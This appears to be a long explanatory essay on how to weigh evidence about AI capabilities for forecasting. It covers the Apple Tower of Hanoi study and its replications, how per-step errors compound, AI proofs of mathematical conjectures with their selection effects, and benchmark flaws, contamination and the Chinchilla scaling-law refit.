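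Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each puzzle. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks and often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

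The River Crossing results were very different. On puzzles that have a solution, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which have very few solutions. Puzzles with a boat for two were among the easiest, and Apple's reply relied on its three-pair puzzle, which used a boat for two. The failure on that puzzle therefore seems not to have generalised even to another company's model from the same year.

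Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed the Hanoi result but rejected Apple's interpretation of it. A general inability to reason does not easily explain why a model can make 200 correct moves in one puzzle but not 255 in another. But the replication used one model and few attempts, so it shows more about how uneven these systems' abilities were than about where their limits lay.

### How errors compound

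Many readers took the suddenness of the collapse as a sign that something in the models had broken. But a model with a small, constant error rate would also collapse suddenly. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this to 50% and solving for n gives:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The chance of success falls to about one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. The table applies the formula to Tower of Hanoi.

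| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically zero | 0.03% | 44% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 53% with six disks to 0.6% with nine, even though its accuracy per move is the same. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticised Apple for not comparing its results with a baseline of this kind.

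Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the reasoning behind this formula in 2023, before the Apple study, to argue that models which write one token after another are "doomed" because their chance of staying on track shrinks exponentially with length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew a hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), where p is its accuracy per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish. If a model's error rate halved every seven months, its horizon would double every seven months, which is the rate METR first reported. Its accuracy per step would rise only from 99% to 99.5% and then 99.75%, so progress on a test of short questions would seem to have nearly stopped.

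Much of the disagreement is therefore about units. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a short test, but it increases the length of task a model can complete tenfold. On Apple's charts, that tenfold increase would appear as only about three extra disks, because each disk doubles the number of moves. The formula converts an error rate into a task length, so neither LeCun nor Sinha and colleagues can use it to predict whether error rates will keep falling.

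The assumption that errors are constant and independent describes real work poorly. Under it, a model's 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure is about 10%, because a model's failures cluster on particular tasks instead of being spread evenly over the steps.

The estimate p^n assumes that errors are independent, and it can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic if a model can notice and fix its mistakes, as programmers usually do when a program crashes. But one mistake can also make others more likely, as Sinha and colleagues showed with a simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet among those that answered without writing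 out their reasoning, even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

To find out why the model's accuracy fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models performed better with a long record, but they still made more errors when it was full of mistakes. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept a steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong.

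Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of words. It still collapsed at eight disks, which suggests that the failures weren't just due to chance. The compounding formula explains why a collapse can be steep, but it doesn't fully explain this one.

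### A million moves without a mistake

Five months after Apple's study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a perfect solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. It got about one move in a thousand wrong, so a single run of a million moves would have had no realistic chance of finishing without an error.

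Their system made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for just the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

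With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting fails if repeated attempts at the same move keep producing the same mistake. This sometimes happened, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any reply that was very long or wrongly formatted, since those tended to come from reasoning that had already gone wrong.

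Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the puzzle up, asking for several moves at a time without using voting, and models still failed at eight disks. Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their addition task and found that it barely helped when a model did the whole sum in one go. A calculation by Meyerson and colleagues suggests why step size matters so much. Two long answers rarely match exactly, so the number of attempts needed to decide the vote grows exponentially with the number of steps in each answer.

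The result means that forecasters can't assume a high error rate per step will by itself keep AI from completing very long tasks, at least when someone can divide the task into tiny steps with one right answer each. But a short program can also solve Tower of Hanoi, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves. They say that they tested execution, not insight, and that nobody yet knows which important problems can't be divided this way.

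### When a failure should change a forecast

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, an Alignment Forum discussion, gives three conditions that a reasoning failure must meet to lengthen timelines: models cannot do the reasoning, much larger models still could not do it, and no surrounding software could work around the problem. Apple's study provides evidence only on the first condition, and only for a restricted set-up.

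Better elicitation can turn a failure into a success. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes called solvable River Crossing puzzles logically impossible. Once it could run code, it solved one with 20 pairs. GPT-4o had the same tools but produced an invalid solution to that puzzle, so tools alone don't explain o4-mini's success.

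Shojaee and colleagues defend testing models without tools by comparing it to a mathematics teacher's ban on calculators. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. That is a fair defence, but it narrows what the experiment can predict. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, asked why discussions of future AI should be confined to the language model when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. A forecast about which jobs AI will do is about the whole system, including its tools. To show that a model's ability to carry out steps unaided matters to such a forecast, someone has to name work in which the system can't use a program to carry them out.

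Evidence of a limit also has to come from current models. When Apple's study appeared, Lawsen could already test newer models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. On the addition task, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All three models came out in 2025, so a forecaster who had taken Gemini's 120 as a limit would have been wrong by a factor of 18 within the year.

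Apple did not compare the models with people. Many competent adults would make a mistake while dictating 1,023 moves, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. Marcus answers in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that people fail because they lack memory, and that a computer with gigabytes of it shouldn't fail for that reason. His answer is reasonable if the claim is that models fall short of an ideal reasoner, but forecasting whether AI will replace workers requires knowing how well the workers perform.

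Even a well-run test of current models measures AI capability at only one point in time. A failure is much better evidence of a limit if it persists through several generations of models while other scores rise, and if there is a reason to expect it to last, such as a shared feature of the models' training. METR's recent finding that models do worse on work that needs judgement at least concerns current models, but it also needs to be repeated on the next generation.

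An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% belief that AI progress will be fast, and thinks a failure at eight disks without tools had a probability of 0.7 if progress will be fast and 0.9 if it will be slow. The likelihood ratio is 0.78, so the failure lowers that belief to 25%. Now suppose instead that four generations of models in a row had failed, with tools and after serious attempts to make them succeed, and that the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.1 if progress will be fast and 0.6 if it will be slow. The belief in fast progress then falls from 30% to about 7%.

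### What became of earlier limits

In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Chan describes the Apple study as just the latest in 60 years of claims that neural networks have fundamental limitations. Chan writes that critics usually take a simplified problem, show that current networks fail on it once it is large enough, and infer a general barrier. An early example is *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain simple networks could not compute some simple functions. The proofs were correct, but networks with more layers can compute those functions, and researchers later learned to train them.

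In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they could not then answer questions that started from B. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, and Olga Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on text in both directions reduces the problem. The weakness seems to be a real consequence of learning from text in one direction, but it was a poor guide to progress because a model that can look a fact up doesn't need to recall it backwards. Models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, kept growing in the years that followed.

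*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same Apple researchers, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems or added an irrelevant remark. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus highlighted the finding that changing names alone could shift results by about 10%, and concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation.

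Marcus's conclusion that this foundation was too weak to support reliable agents has mostly not held up. AI agents now finish software tasks that take people hours, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, though models are still not reliable enough for many jobs. The original study included an early sign of this progress, since OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost far less accuracy to the irrelevant remarks than the weakest models did. Models are still sensitive to wording, but this has not prevented the progress that Marcus thought it would.

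These cases are a reason for caution about the next claimed limit, but they don't show how often models overcome such limits. Chan listed the examples from memory, and people are more likely to remember the limits that models overcame.

The critics' best reply is that fixing a failure may leave its cause in place. Once a puzzle becomes famous, a company can train its next model on puzzles like it. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) notes that practice on a benchmark's sample problems can raise a model's score without improving its general reasoning. Marcus thinks the underlying cause is distribution shift, meaning that networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training, and he says he has been demonstrating this since 1998. On this view, the Hanoi and kiwi failures share that cause, and fixing them one at a time is little evidence that it has been removed. In *Five quick updates*, he cites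 LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark designed to resist contamination, where the models of mid-2025 scored zero on the hard problems.

This reply is good because critics can test it. If the cause is still there, each new model should keep failing on new kinds of problem it wasn't trained for, even as the famous failures disappear. The addition task helps test this because it generates fresh questions, so GPT-5 cannot have memorised the answers, though it could still have been trained on similar tasks. Marcus accepts that networks handle unfamiliar problems somewhat better than they did in 1998, and for a forecast the rate of that improvement matters more than whether the weakness has a single cause. He also quotes, with approval, an engineer's description of language models as decent solvers of "already solved problems", but that description is hard to defend now that AI systems have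 proved theorems that mathematicians had not.

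## What a single striking success shows

A single success can refute a claim about limits much more decisively than a single failure can support one. The claim that no AI can solve a famous open problem in mathematics covers every AI and every attempt, so one verified solution proves it wrong. Researchers call such a case an existence proof. It does not require a representative sample, and it is valid even if the system failed a thousand times first.

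If AI cannot solve a certain kind of problem, the probability that it solves one is zero, so a single success should change the mind of anyone who was not already certain that it can't. But the same success does little to distinguish "AI can solve one such problem in ten" from "AI can solve one in a thousand", because it is possible under both. Forecasts usually depend on how often AI succeeds, at what cost and on which other problems, and one success leaves those questions open.

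### Three results from 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would also happen for the best possible arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

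The model generalised Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural next step is to choose a richer number system and take points from larger and larger regions of it. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Sawin explains that this step discourages people because it gives the same bound as Erdős's grid in every such system, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complex number systems.

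OpenAI's staff chose the problem, along with other Erdős problems, to test the model. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then improved the write-up using OpenAI's Codex. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version.

One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction" would already take an expert much of the way. He guesses that the list would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related Erdős problem.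 The success therefore did not show whether AI could find proofs that need many hints, though Gowers bet that it would soon solve problems nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

The Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always reverse the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who set the company's Claude Fable 5 to work on it during the football World Cup final on 19 July. The result was this map:

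F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, but F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A student can confirm this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day after the match, also confirms it with a proof-checking program. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel at once, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. That counts against the idea that AI finds counterexamples just by trying enough candidates. The conjecture is still open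 in two dimensions.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the points where a function called zeta equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, lie on a single line. The positions of these points govern how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, less than four months after the report, so Claude's failure was not evidence of a lasting limit.

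Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards an approach he thought promising, and Claude developed the arguments, some of which went beyond the mathematics he knew. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Within a day, members of the Lean community had certified it with several independently written checkers.

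One of Gowers's reasons for relief doesn't apply to the Riemann result, because it is a proof of a famous conjecture and not a counterexample. It is harder to say whether the proof needs a long list of hints, because nobody yet fully understands it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different.

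### Correct, as announced, and new

Lean's checking program can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a person still has to judge whether the statement written in Lean is the conjecture named in the title. The program won't detect a mismatch, because it will correctly certify a proof of the wrong statement. A mismatch was easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's standard library already contained the statement and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

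In October OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe forces inside the atom, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside physicists reviewed it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

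Mistakes are more common in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI-based proof checker, found a nontrivial error in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these errors, although the main conclusions still held after they were corrected. In another manuscript, on a 2022 conjecture, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. Forecasters should therefore give much less weight to an unchecked AI proof than to one that a formal checker has passed.

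A correct proof of the right theorem may still not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. On his site, "open" meant only that he was not aware of a solution. Weil deleted the post. The mathematics was sound, so catching the mistake took someone who knew the problems and could recognise the sources. Finding a forgotten paper is useful and is good evidence that a model can search the literature, but it is very weak evidence that the model can do original research.

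Most results fall somewhere between a copied solution and a wholly original one, so forecasts should consider how much a result owes to earlier work. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). The success is therefore strong evidence that AI can complete a very difficult programme that a person has laid out, but weaker evidence that it could have devised the programme. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the unsolved half of the problem, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is far off. If AI solved it soon,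 that would be better evidence that AI can devise new approaches.

The unit distance proof also did not mention closely related earlier ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that when a person fails to cite such work, colleagues assume the person came up with the ideas independently. They can't assume this of a model that has in some sense read everything.

### Successes without the failures

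Wood also warns that a success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Suppose a system can solve 1% of open problems and its makers try it on 700. They will have seven solutions to announce, and the public will probably hear nothing about the other 693. The table shows why news that a system has solved at least one problem is poor evidence of its success rate.

| Success rate per problem | Expected solutions from 700 problems | Chance of at least one |
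|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 70 | practically 100% |

Publishing how many problems an AI system tried and how many it solved gives much better evidence of its success rate than reporting a single success. Suppose a system tries 700 problems. Learning only that it solved at least one favours a 1% success rate over a 0.1% rate by a likelihood ratio of about 2, and barely helps distinguish 1% from 10%. Learning that it solved exactly seven favours 1% over 0.1% by a ratio of more than 10,000.

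In early 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and resolving 13. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, which is 0.7% of the problems tried, and the other eight were already in the literature. Tao also keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which notes where earlier solutions have turned up. The list is a good guide to which results are new, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because people who get nothing useful from a model seldom report it.

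Success rates vary widely with the task. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial on 67 problems of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better mathematical constructions. The system slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. These success rates are much higher than 0.7%, but slightly improving a known construction is usually much easier than fully solving a problem.

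The fairest comparisons fix the problems in advance. In the second round of a test called First Proof, the organisers gave four outside systems ten problems and 24 hours, allowed no human help, and sent each submission to two or three referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces the decisions. On a problem in lattice theory, the systems from OpenAI and UCLA passed, Princeton's failed, and ETH Zurich's submitted nothing, which counted as a failure. The paper also reports its own comparison of four other set-ups, which solved 4, 6, 7 and 10 of the ten problems. A success rate, like a benchmark score, therefore depends on elicitation as well as the underlying model.

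The computing resources used for such results also vary. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve that problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. By contrast, noze puts the computing cost of ten other OpenAI results, released in August, at about $2,000 in total.

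Selection matters less as successes accumulate. According to Hindustan Times, AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports progress on 372 problems in one OpenAI release, some of it only partial. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that many results in so many fields. The number of attempts still matters for forecasting whether AI will solve the next problem, since 372 results would be 37% of 1,000 attempts but under 0.4% of 100,000.

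The problems that AI has solved may also differ from those it hasn't. Bloom argues that people missed the unit distance construction because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and also know the relevant theory. Wood thinks that the right group of experts, if asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. If AI is clearing a backlog of problems that people had neglected in this way, the rate of discovery could fall once the backlog runs out, even if the models keep improving. Neglect does not explain the Riemann hypothesis well, because generations of mathematicians had worked on it.

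### From mathematics to other work

OpenAI argues that the model behind the unit distance proof can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant fields and satisfy expert reviewers, and that these abilities should also be useful in biology, engineering and, above all, AI research. It adds that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics. The mathematician Arul Shankar, who studied the model's written reasoning, concluded that current models can have original ideas and carry them through.

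Critics reply that mathematics is an unusually favourable case. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala says the result shows what language models can do when the target is fixed and the criteria for success are written down. The theory already existed, someone had found a strategy, and a computer could check the answer line by line. None of this is true of quantum gravity, where physicists have not agreed on what to prove.

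Automatic checking helps during training because a company can give a model huge numbers of problems, have a program mark the answers, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to the correct ones. No program can mark a business plan or a theory of history as easily or reliably. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, but this only partly addresses the limitation, because a general-purpose model can still have practiced heavily on problems that a program can mark.

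Checking also helps when people use the model. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of being right. With 10,000 independent attempts, at least one correct proof is almost certain, and a checker will find it. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the 10,000 answers at random still has only a 0.1% chance of being right. A system that solves famous problems this way could therefore be nearly useless on an equally hard question whose answers nobody can check.

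The mathematical results are thus strong evidence about work with a reliable and quick test of success, which includes some programming and algorithm design, and much weaker evidence about open-ended work. Mathematics can also help show how far the ability carries over, because some of what mathematicians do can't be graded by a program. They choose which questions are worth asking, frame definitions, build theories and try to understand why proofs work. Henry Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an AI proof, which begins where one of his own papers stopped, didn't give him that understanding. He expected to be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not see why anyone would have thought of the approach. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories and asking good questions too. Success at those tasks would be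 better evidence about open-ended work than another solved conjecture.

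## Whether a benchmark result can be repeated and means what it says

A benchmark score is harder to check than a mathematical proof, which either passes a checker or fails, because the score combines hundreds of answers to questions that people had to choose, word and decide how to mark. A forecaster who relies on the score needs to know how much of it comes from luck, faulty questions or memorised answers, and whether the questions test the ability the benchmark is named after.

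### Luck in the choice of questions

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, ±3.5 points, so the model's success rate over an unlimited supply of similar tasks is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. For the same score on a 30-question exam, the margin would be ±14 points.

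The margin of error on the gap between two such models is ±5 points if each was tested on a separate set of 500 tasks, and usually smaller if both were tested on the same set. Suppose both are tested on the same 500 tasks, and the new model solves 40 that the old one failed but fails 10 that the old one solved. The gain is six points, with a margin of only ±2.7.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and a random sample of the subject. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. Questions also come in clusters. The 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified come from at most 12 software projects, so a model that misunderstands one project may fail many tasks for the same reason.

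The formula also does not account for how testers present the questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study, on 14 shared benchmarks. On four that required an exact written answer, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the new prompts did not. On the other ten it was 0.74. Both figures are rough because the comparison covered only three models. Adding more questions would not remove a difference caused by the prompts.

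### Faulty questions and contamination

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test in announcements of new models. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix. The model's change passes if it satisfies hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers vet 1,699 such tasks and kept 500.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be slowing, as the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing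 the fix. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

That share is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those tasks fairly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The record was within three points of that ceiling, so the slowdown is weak evidence that models had stopped improving. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks that were hardest for its model, where flaws were most likely.

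The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled which later version of the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This is good evidence that all three had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this had added to their scores.

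Flawed tests lower the score of a model that programs well and memorised answers raise it, but the two errors do not simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the original fix can also supply the function name that others would have to guess. Near the maximum score, most of the remaining points come from flawed tasks, so a higher score increasingly reflects what the model saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score for this reason. METR keeps most of its tasks private to reduce the same risk.

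OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a period that began before the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, some of which had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. But even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing them all, that would explain only about 30 points of the 57-point rise, and the other 27 would have come from sound tasks. A forecaster can still conclude that models improved a lot in those eight months, but should not rely on the exact rate.

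### Reanalysing the Chinchilla scaling law

Errors can also enter when researchers fit a formula to their measurements. The best-known example in AI forecasting concerns a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error at predicting text falls as developers increase its size and training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training data. They concluded that developers should increase both at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

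Hoffmann and colleagues reached this conclusion by three methods. For the third, they fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no amount of either can remove. Developers and theorists widely reused the fitted numbers.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce that fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and computing budget, and the dot's colour gave the model's error. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

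| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Avoidable error left at Chinchilla's size | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The published fit had two warning signs. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself pointed to about 20. It also gave one exponent a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the software stop before it reached the best fit.

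The refit still supports the main conclusion, that model size and data should be scaled equally, and brings the third method into line with the others. Other companies have also found roughly equal scaling in new experiments, although DeepSeek found that the best ratio depends on data quality. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the models' recorded sizes and found that the key results survived sizable errors. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the original paper's data with a more precise method and also supported equal scaling.

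Forecasts that used the formula itself did need to change. At 70 tokens per parameter, a given computing budget requires almost twice as much text as at 20, so a forecaster who believed the published fit would have expected developers to run short of text sooner. In the last row of the table, calculated from the two formulas, a model of Chinchilla's size has about a third less avoidable error left than the published fit implied. The refit is also much less certain, and for training runs of 10^26 operations or more it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A forecaster still has to establish separately what a model with a given prediction error can do.

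### What the questions measure

A benchmark score can be precise, uncontaminated and correctly analysed and still measure something other than the ability in its name. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the 445 papers they reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and 32.4% compared models with people. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. The review covered leading academic conferences, so it missed many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

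*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examined BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks.

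The correlation between "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores doesn't prove that they measure the same ability. Stronger models could be better at two separate abilities, and the study did not control for overall strength. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age.

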